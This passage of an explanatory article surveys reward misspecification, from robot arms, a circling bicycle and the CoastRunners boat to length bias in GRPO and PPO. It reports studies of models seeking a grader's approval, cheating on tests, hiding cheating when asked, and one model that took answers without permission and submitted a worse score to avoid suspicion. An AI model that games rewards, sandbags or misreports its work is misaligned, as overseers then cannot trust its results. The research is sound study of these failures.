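| Absolute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Squared | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The squared term gives the arm almost no reason to finish, and the exponential term gives it almost no reason to set out. Most of the failures fit this. In the pointing task, the fingertip has to stay inside a virtual sphere for half a second. Without a bonus, arms trained with the squared distance and any of the effort models "tend to stop short of the target", as Selder and colleagues put it. Holding an arm up takes constant muscular effort, so stopping short may well be the best policy here, as it is for a robot arm that pays for voltage. With the exponential term, arms under three of the effort models sometimes stayed outstretched and never got inside the sphere, even when there was a bonus. (Without a bonus, the exponential term combined with JAC or CTC also produced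 arms that stopped short, which the table alone does not explain.)

Engel and Babuška's reward had no bonus for reaching the target, and results from the simulated arms suggest that one might have helped. An arm that stops even slightly short gets none of the bonus. In the button task, arms trained with the absolute distance and a bonus succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time under every effort model, while arms without a bonus stayed below 25 per cent. Successful arms trained with the squared distance took considerably longer per button, which matches the slower movements Engel and Babuška got from the quadratic reward. The ranking of the absolute and exponential terms is less certain, because the exponential term did better under most effort models in the earlier experiment.

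The bonus also has to be the right size. With a bonus of 0.25, the arms approached the buttons but typically failed to press them. Very large bonuses slowed training. Without an effort penalty or a distance term, learning levelled off after 12 million steps with a bonus of 8 and after 24 million with a bonus of 100. In tracking, where the arm collects the bonus at every step it is on target, a bonus of 8 made the arm less accurate.

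Selder and colleagues advise designers to begin with a distance term and a bonus, and to add an effort penalty only if the arm trembles or moves erratically. They tested this on a typing task, where the arm got at most 10 per cent of characters wrong without an effort penalty and under 20 per cent with one. Leaving out either the distance term or the bonus raised the error rate above 75 per cent. They tested only reaching movements, and the advice is sensible for those.

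### Paid twice for the same progress

A reward function can also fail when it rewards progress without penalizing the loss of that progress. The classic example is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated bicycle to balance and then travel to a goal a kilometre away.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article for a Danish physics magazine, describes a computer that learned to balance a bicycle when its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

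To guide the bicycle to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. The bicycle went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal, but according to the 1998 paper, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), it circled the starting point.

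Klassen's slides include a small example of the problem. The bicycle needs three steps, each with a reward of −1, to reach the last stop before the goal, and the final step earns 100. The designer adds 3 for each of the three steps in the right direction. Riding straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Taking one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this for ever, so without discounting the best policy never reaches the goal.

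Which behavior is better depends on the discount factor. At 0.97, riding to the goal is worth about 97 and going back and forth only about 17. Going back and forth is worth more only when the discount factor is above roughly 0.995. A discount factor close to 1 protects the robot arm against a lasting error, but in Klassen's example it makes an endless series of small rewards worth more than one large reward.

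The learner in the real bicycle experiment may not have found its best policy either. A bicycle riding straight at a distant goal collects the guidance reward all the way, while a circling one collects it about half the time. Riding straight should therefore have scored higher, unless the run was long enough for endless circling to catch up. The reward did not discourage circling, but the learner may also have converged on it because it was easy to learn. In Klassen's example, a penalty of 3 for each step away removes the incentive to go back and forth, because a step forward and a step back then add up to a loss of 2.

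Rewarding intermediate steps sometimes works as intended. When Selder and colleagues added a bonus for touching the joystick to a task that involved parking a toy car, the success rate stayed at 100 per cent and the car became slightly faster. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares two policies for racing along a trail. One learned from runs that ended whenever the robot left the trail, and the other from a continuous reward for following it. In simulation both kept to the trail equally well, but the policy with the continuous reward was slightly faster, at 2.73 metres per second against 2.58.

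### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a good score would mean a good race.

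The learner found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, hitting each one just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

In a later account of the boat, *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say that the agent was given the target points as extra guidance. According to OpenAI, the points were how the game keeps score. The researchers had therefore adopted an existing formula without knowing what else could earn points, rather than writing a bad one themselves.

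OpenAI reports that the boat scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so the behavior that maximizes the reward is not the intended one. The robot arm's two policies left open whether its reward had the same flaw.

An agent is rewarded only once for finishing a race, but it can keep collecting reward from targets that reappear. Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in two Atari games where the reward came from a model trained on human judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The model rewarded the agent for being on the way to the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, which earned reward from the model but no points in the game.

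*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that some of its racing agents gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. The researchers therefore measured how long each agent spent off the course and in contact with other cars, and counted any agent over the limits as finishing last. They set the limits at the worst values from five training runs of GT Sophy, an established racing agent, so the test still allowed some driving off the course and some contact.

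### The block that turned over

In an experiment published in 2017, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Instead, it turned the red block upside down. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block, and turning the block over put that face on top. The reward looks reasonable because a block that stays up by itself must be resting on something.

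Stacking raises the red block's bottom face by the height of the blue block, and flipping raises it by the height of the red block. If the blocks are equally tall, both results earn the same reward per step. But flipping is much easier and presumably quicker, and with discounting, a learner that starts collecting reward sooner has a higher return.

Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions that the formula left out: the red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. Both are obvious once someone has seen the flip. They also mention a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged its success on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

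Selder and colleagues' arms did something similar when their reward depended only on the distance from the finger to the button. They touched the buttons from the side without pressing them, and in the typing task an arm tried to press the keys from below. The distance is zero on contact from any direction, so Selder and colleagues used a bonus for an actual press to distinguish pressing from touching.

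### Loopholes and wrong prices

The boat and the Lego arm found *loopholes*, ways of earning the reward that their designers had not imagined. The 2014 robot arm found no loophole. Its designers had deliberately penalized both error and speed, but the penalty for the last few degrees of error turned out to be too small to make the arm correct them.

If a reward's terms are badly weighted, an engineer can explore the problem by changing the weights. As the effort weight rises, Selder and colleagues' arms go from pressing every button to pressing only one, and lowering the weight makes them press the others again. Changing weights would not help the Lego arm, because its reward has only one term, and multiplying the height by ten still rewards flipping the block as much as stacking it. To fix this, the designer has to realise that a block can lie upside down.

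The boat's failure falls somewhere between a badly weighted reward and a loophole. A large enough reward for finishing would have made staying in the lagoon the worse option, but only someone who already knew about the lagoon could say how large it had to be. Selder and colleagues found both kinds of failure in the same arm. The penalty for effort was too high when effort dominated the reward, and there was a loophole when touching a button counted as much as pressing it.

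Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the task description "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". That explanation is right for the boat and the block. It fits the robot arm much less well, because the best policy for the idealised version reaches the target. It also fits poorly with the simulated arms that did not move despite a bonus of 50.

A surprising solution is not necessarily a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016 and helped it win. They place the two on a spectrum and concede that no objective test separates such solutions. The distinction depends mostly on what the designer intended. AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win, and the move served that purpose. Even the boat succeeds if the designer only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score, which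 is what OpenAI's internal benchmark measured.

Loopholes are probably overrepresented in the published record. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. A burning boat going in circles is easy to recognise and remember, but an arm that stops 8 degrees low looks like an ordinary bad controller, and its designer is likely to change a weight without reporting the problem. Selder and colleagues published 517 of their trained policies, including the ones that failed, so other researchers can at least examine the less striking failures for this one kind of arm.

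## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning show the same fault?

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to write longer answers that are no more likely to be correct. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers grew steadily longer as the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it to solve problems by trial and error. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of this growth came from the training formula, though many researchers had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

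In this kind of training, the language model is the policy. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers normally set the discount factor to 1, which removes the discounting that made the arm's lasting error reduce its return so little. A long wrong answer and a short wrong answer therefore have the same return.

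### Why long wrong answers cost less

DeepSeek used an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question, and the program computes each answer's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward $R_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. It does this by maximising

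$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{L_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\left[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right]$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $S_i$ is a sum over those tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip limits how far one update can move that probability. The trouble comes from the division by $L_i$, which spreads an answer's advantage thinly over its tokens.

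Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong answers, and the wrong ones are 100 and 1,000 tokens long. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives each wrong answer an advantage of −1. Dividing this by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore penalises each token of the long answer a tenth as much, although both answers are equally wrong. For correct answers, the same division favours the short ones.

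Apart from the clip, these updates are the ones a learner would make if its score for an answer were $A_i/L_i$. Under that score, a model that has already gone wrong and cannot recover does best to keep writing. This closely resembles the arm's fault, where squaring and discounting left almost no penalty for the last 8 degrees of error. Dividing by length likewise leaves almost no penalty for the extra tokens of a failed answer. But the arm's designers had written the squares into their reward, whereas DeepSeek's reward did not depend on length. Here the learning algorithm maximises something other than the return, so a designer could not find the fault by inspecting the reward function.

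*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the bias "not very significant" in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. The balance does hold for the totals. In the example above, the push towards short correct answers and the push towards long wrong ones cancel if there is no sign in the text so far of whether the answer will succeed. But there usually is some sign, and if the text shows that the model is stuck, only the push towards length remains.

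Liu and colleagues tested their explanation with a corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition problems for high-school students. With both versions, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented most of this further growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy.

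The comparison is not quite clean, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, and it could affect length too. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some independent support. It found that models fine-tuned on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than models fine-tuned on correct answers alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that difficult training questions strengthen the pressure towards longer answers, because the model gets more of them wrong.

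These findings do not show that long reasoning is useless, since answers also grew longer under the corrected algorithm while the model was improving. But Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, used phrases such as "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

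### The same effect in an older algorithm

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trace a similar effect to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a critic, as the robot arm's learner did. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in many attempts, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. As the answers grew longer, the loss that PPO minimises fell.

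PPO works out each token's advantage from the critic's prediction errors later in the answer, multiplying an error $k$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^k$. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.95. If the critic's estimate hardly changes along the way, the only large error is the one at the end, $R$, which is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. The program then averages the advantages over all $T$ tokens:

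$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A_t \approx \frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} = \frac{20R}{T}$$

With $R = -0.5$, the average is −0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

They reject Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor. That is true, but the correct formula has the sum and no divisor, so GRPO still gives long answers too little weight by comparison. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the $T$ in the PPO result also comes from an average over the answer's length. Liu and colleagues found that same average in five popular PPO programs, although PPO's own formula does not contain it. Without the average, the total in the example is −10 at either length.

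The falling loss is weaker evidence than Fatemi and colleagues suggest, because an average of this kind has to shrink as answers grow, whatever makes them grow. The distribution of the penalty across tokens explains the longer answers more convincingly. A token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6 per cent of the final token's share, so the updates mostly discourage the last few tokens, including the one that ends the answer, and the model becomes less likely to stop. The mistake that spoiled the answer thousands of tokens earlier receives almost no penalty.

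The effect also occurs only if the critic is inaccurate. A perfect critic would predict −0.5 for a problem that the model always fails, so $R$ would be zero and training would not favour longer or shorter answers. Fatemi and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that $R$ has the same sign as the reward.

GRPO had the opposite effect on unsolvable problems, making answers shorter. When every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, and the only term left is a penalty for drifting from the original model. In Fatemi and colleagues' run on four such problems, the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because a short answer incurs less of that penalty. The model was equally unsuccessful with both algorithms, so its failures did not in themselves require longer reasoning.

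### Short answers and lost accuracy

Long answers are slow and expensive to generate, so developers also try to shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues took two models that DeepSeek had released and trained them further with PPO on just eight mathematics problems, which the models could solve at least occasionally. The reward had no term for length, but the answers still became much shorter because PPO tends to produce shorter answers when rewards are positive.

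| Benchmark | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: tokens | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

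Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved. The average over the four benchmarks rose slightly, but the whole rise came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both models lost between one and three percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks. Some of these losses are too small to mean much. On AIME, the smaller model's drop was three answers out of 120 (30 problems with four attempts at each). On MATH500, the drop was 64 answers out of 2,000, which is harder to attribute to chance.

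The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. The figures in the table come from tests that allowed some randomness in this choice. When the smaller model always picked the most probable token, its accuracy on MATH500 was 70 per cent before the extra training and 81 per cent after it.

A *length penalty* reduces the reward by some amount for each token in the answer. On MATH500, longer answers raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and used 2,877 more tokens, a gain of about 0.011 of a correct answer per thousand extra tokens. A penalty per thousand tokens above 0.011 of the reward for a correct answer is therefore enough to give the shorter, less accurate model more reward. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a company that pays for every token may be happy to give up three points of accuracy to cut its bill by more than half. The arm that stopped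 short had no such advantage, because it was both slower and less accurate.

The penalty becomes a mistake when the same rate applies to every question. At 0.011 per thousand tokens, an attempt of 10,000 tokens loses 0.11 in reward. If the model solves such a problem one time in fifty, an attempt gains only 0.02 on average before the penalty, so the best policy is to give up at once. Selder and colleagues' simulated arms had a similar problem when the penalty for effort was so large that staying still brought more reward than reaching for the button. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) deals with this by making the penalty large for easy problems and very small for difficult ones. It also gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whatever its length, so a long failed attempt scores no worse than a short one.

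*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows that the length of a model's answers can be sensitive to the choice of rewards and penalties. With ordinary GRPO and a reward for the outcome alone, the answers shrank almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. Adding a reward for good reasoning steps and a length penalty made the length stable. When the researchers removed only the penalty, the answers grew out of control without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

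### Learning what the grader rewards

Developers often train programming models with a *grader*, which automatically runs tests or applies other criteria to the model's work. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they intend behaves identically to one that tries to get the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell these models apart.

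Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The researchers then compared how the copies behaved on the same task. The more each copy follows the grader's preference as described in its documents, the more *reward-seeking* the model is. The researchers used documents, although stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, because the model might have treated such a statement as false or as a sign of a test.

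Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points while OpenAI was training it to be more capable. These versions had received no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor something and can finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
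|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had seen any documents, so the first set did not make it less honest. The 9 per cent is more striking, because it means that the late version kept its promise mainly when it had learned that the grader would reward it for that. The early version became more honest after either set, perhaps because both contain a lot about honesty.

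In other tests, Højmark and colleagues invented preferences about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 programming tasks. As training progressed, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, the effect changed comparatively little. It is therefore unlikely that later versions simply absorb documents more readily.

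They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. On average, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

The study measures what models do, which can differ from how much they reason about the grader. On targeted tests, two of the o3 versions mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed some cases. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single training run of an older model. OpenAI had also not yet given these versions safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence of how its released models behave.

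### Where the comparison with the arm fails

Nothing in the robot arm's policy represented the reward function. If Engel and Babuška had switched learning off after training and then changed the weights in the reward formula, the arm would have kept stopping 8 degrees too low. By contrast, the late version of o3 changed its behavior after reading about the grader, without any further reward.

Correcting the reward may be less effective for a language model that can represent its grader than for the robot arm. If accurate movement scores higher, an arm that learns to move accurately has solved the problem. A language model given a correct reward may behave well in training only to obtain that reward, and then behave differently elsewhere, for example when it concludes that no grader is present. Training cannot easily remove this tendency, because a reward-seeking model with accurate beliefs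 about the grader scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A badly weighted reward could not have produced that behaviour in the arm, because the behaviour required the model to consider how a reader would interpret its score.

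### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test of how often AI agents cheat. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude and Grok models.

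| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to the choice of scenarios, but small differences near the top mean little. For example, a model could average 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others.

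The table compares developers with one another and does not show whether each company's models have improved. Gray Swan's idea of cheating is also broad. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a harmful shortcut, but it looks more like carelessness than an attempt to deceive a grader.

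In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated at least once, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent, or 67 of 475 runs, for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Typical methods included searching the internet for a published solution and attacking systems outside the task.

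The models tested in July and December faced different tasks under different rules, so the fall from 14 per cent to 1 per cent does not necessarily show progress. On another test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, while the highest rate among 13 models was 13.9 per cent.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it has read about how its work is checked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen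 an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

These results only partly fit the explanation that the model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which a model acting only to gain approval would have had no reason to do, so some of the cheating probably spread by imitation alone.

Low cheating rates are hard to interpret because a model may be doing what the user wants, or it may expect the evaluator to mark cheating down. Højmark and colleagues found an example of the latter when they openly stated the conflicting preferences of the grader and the user in the prompt. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that the user preferred.

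## How can a designer find the mismatch?

A learning curve plots the total reward, which is calculated from the same reward function that may be wrong. The robot arm's curve rose and levelled off normally even though the arm stopped 8 degrees too low. A level curve means only that the learner has stopped improving. The plot doesn't show the total that an accurate arm would earn, and if the reward ranks a bad movement above a good one, a higher curve can mean that the arm is performing worse. Unless the designer has built the reward so that reaching a known return guarantees a good policy, they need evidence other than the return to find a mismatch.

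### Measuring the behaviour separately

The usual control engineering measures are enough for the arm. A program can log the angle during each trial, average it over the last half-second and subtract the target, which gives the steady-state error. An arm that stops short of the target can still settle quickly, so it is safer to define settling time as how long the arm takes to come within, say, half a degree of the target and stay there. The designer should also count how many training runs meet that tolerance, because an average can hide a few terrible runs among many good ones.

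*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used separate measures of this kind when 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simulated driving. The researchers checked the resulting behaviour for seven violations, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept these measures out of the reward and treated them as unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code.

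The return is still worth reporting, because readers can't tell from the number of crashes alone whether the learner failed to maximise the reward or the reward favoured crashing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* looked closely at eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and only three of them reported the return. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends writing separate formulas for the outcome and the hints, and plotting the total with and without the hints during training. If the total with the hints keeps rising while the total without them falls, the hints are probably causing the problem.

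### Eight checks on the formula

A designer can find some faults before any training. Knox and his co-authors list eight "sanity checks" in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The last column of the table applies the checks to the arm's quadratic reward.

| Check | Question for the designer | The arm's reward |
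|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include guidance on how to do the task? | Yes, the speed penalty |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two behaviours differently from what people agree on? | Yes (worked out below) |
| Risk tolerance | How high a risk of disaster is still worth taking under this reward? | Hardly applies |
| Learnable loophole | Does the reward encourage a bad habit of the trained policy? | Apparently not (see below) |
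| Missing attribute | Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Effort, left out on purpose |
| Redundant attribute | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust it until one learner behaved well? | Not reported |
| Incomplete description | Is the whole problem written down, including the discount factor? | No discount factor |

The review applied the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping, extra reward for behaviour that usually helps. One penalised every lane change, which also discouraged the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another rewarded a racing car for staying in the middle of the track, and its designers noticed that this kept the car off the best line.

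The second check, which is the easiest to carry out, is to write down two behaviours that everyone would rank the same way and add up the reward for each. In Knox's slides, a car earns 1 point for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that crashes after four steps of progress therefore scores 3, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The review found the same fault in real rewards. In one of the ten papers it examined in detail, a collision appears to be impossible. Of the other nine rewards, seven gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. With the reward from the driving simulator CARLA, a car that crashed after 500 metres scored about 501 points, while a parked car scored 0.

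### One crash in six crossings

The two rewards that passed this test did badly on the third check, which measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. One was for a car crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. It correctly ranks a successful crossing, which takes about 4 seconds and has a return of 0.8, above waiting until the 20-second limit, which has a return of −1, and ranks both above crashing halfway, which has a return of −10.1.

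But suppose that a car succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Driving and waiting have the same expected return when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1, \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

This value of $p$ is the *indifference point*. Above it, driving earns more reward on average than waiting, so a car that completes just over five crossings per crash scores better by driving. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is roughly one crash every 110 metres.

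The other reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point at about one crash per kilometre. Under it, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the review's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would still earn more reward by driving than by staying parked. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and the review had to assume some speeds and distances, but errors of that kind are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

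A larger collision penalty would fix the ranking. To match the drunk teenagers, who by this estimate drive roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, the intersection reward would need a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. The usual objection is that a beginner would crash so often it would learn not to move. The review suggests starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. Both seem sensible, though the review did not test either.

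### Ranking the arm's movements

A designer can make the same comparison for the arm in a few minutes, using two movements from the earlier calculation. One stops on the target after a fifth of a second, and the other is 9 per cent slower and stops 8.1 degrees short. Anyone who has read the specification would prefer the first, but with a discount factor of 0.97 it receives the larger total penalty, 113.6 against 105.9.

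The designer has to calculate returns with the discount factor used in training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calculates them without discounting, even though nearly all the papers it reviews used discounting in training. This hardly matters for the intersection, where a discount factor of 0.99 per step raises the requirement from five crossings per crash to just under seven. For the arm, leaving out discounting would hide the fault, because the accurate movement has the higher return when there is no discounting or time limit.

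Knox also recommends calculating how long discounting takes to shrink a reward to a tenth of its full value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, it takes 23 seconds, which is short for a car journey. For the arm, with a discount factor of 0.97 and steps of 0.02 seconds, it takes 1.5 seconds, more than seven times the length of the swing. That looks long enough, so a designer who relied on this check would see no reason to worry about the lasting error.

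A designer can test for a loophole by changing a trained policy's bad behaviour just enough to make it acceptable, then scoring both versions with the reward function. An arm that creeps through the last 8.1 degrees receives a lower total penalty than one that stops short, so the reward does not encourage stopping short, even though it ranks the two fast movements in the wrong order. This test needs no optimiser, unlike the comparison with the best possible policy.

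### What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers adjust the reward until the learner behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers studied the consequences in *Hungry Thirsty*, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

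How well a reward function works in practice depends a great deal on the learner. In the first experiment, the researchers used a simple algorithm called Q-learning to train agents with 5,196 different reward functions. They ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each result averaged only ten runs, but the differences remained when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times.

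In the second experiment, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues could test 22 of them for *overfitting*, which here means adjusting a reward so closely to one learner that it works badly with others. They counted 15 as having overfitted, because a reward each had tried and rejected did much better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. With the algorithm DDQN, for example, one participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one scored 1,031. The test is rather harsh, since a participant could be counted as overfitting because of a bad result with just one algorithm, and the researchers used their own settings instead of the participants'.

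Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task when the food and water were far apart. The researchers computed these policies directly, so the failures did not come from a learning algorithm.

Booth and colleagues trace this mainly to how people chose the numbers. Most participants (83 per cent) rated how good each state seemed, without adding up the reward over time. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and keep drinking. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so eating gives the agent about 10 points, and if the water is nine steps away, the agent loses about 9 walking back.

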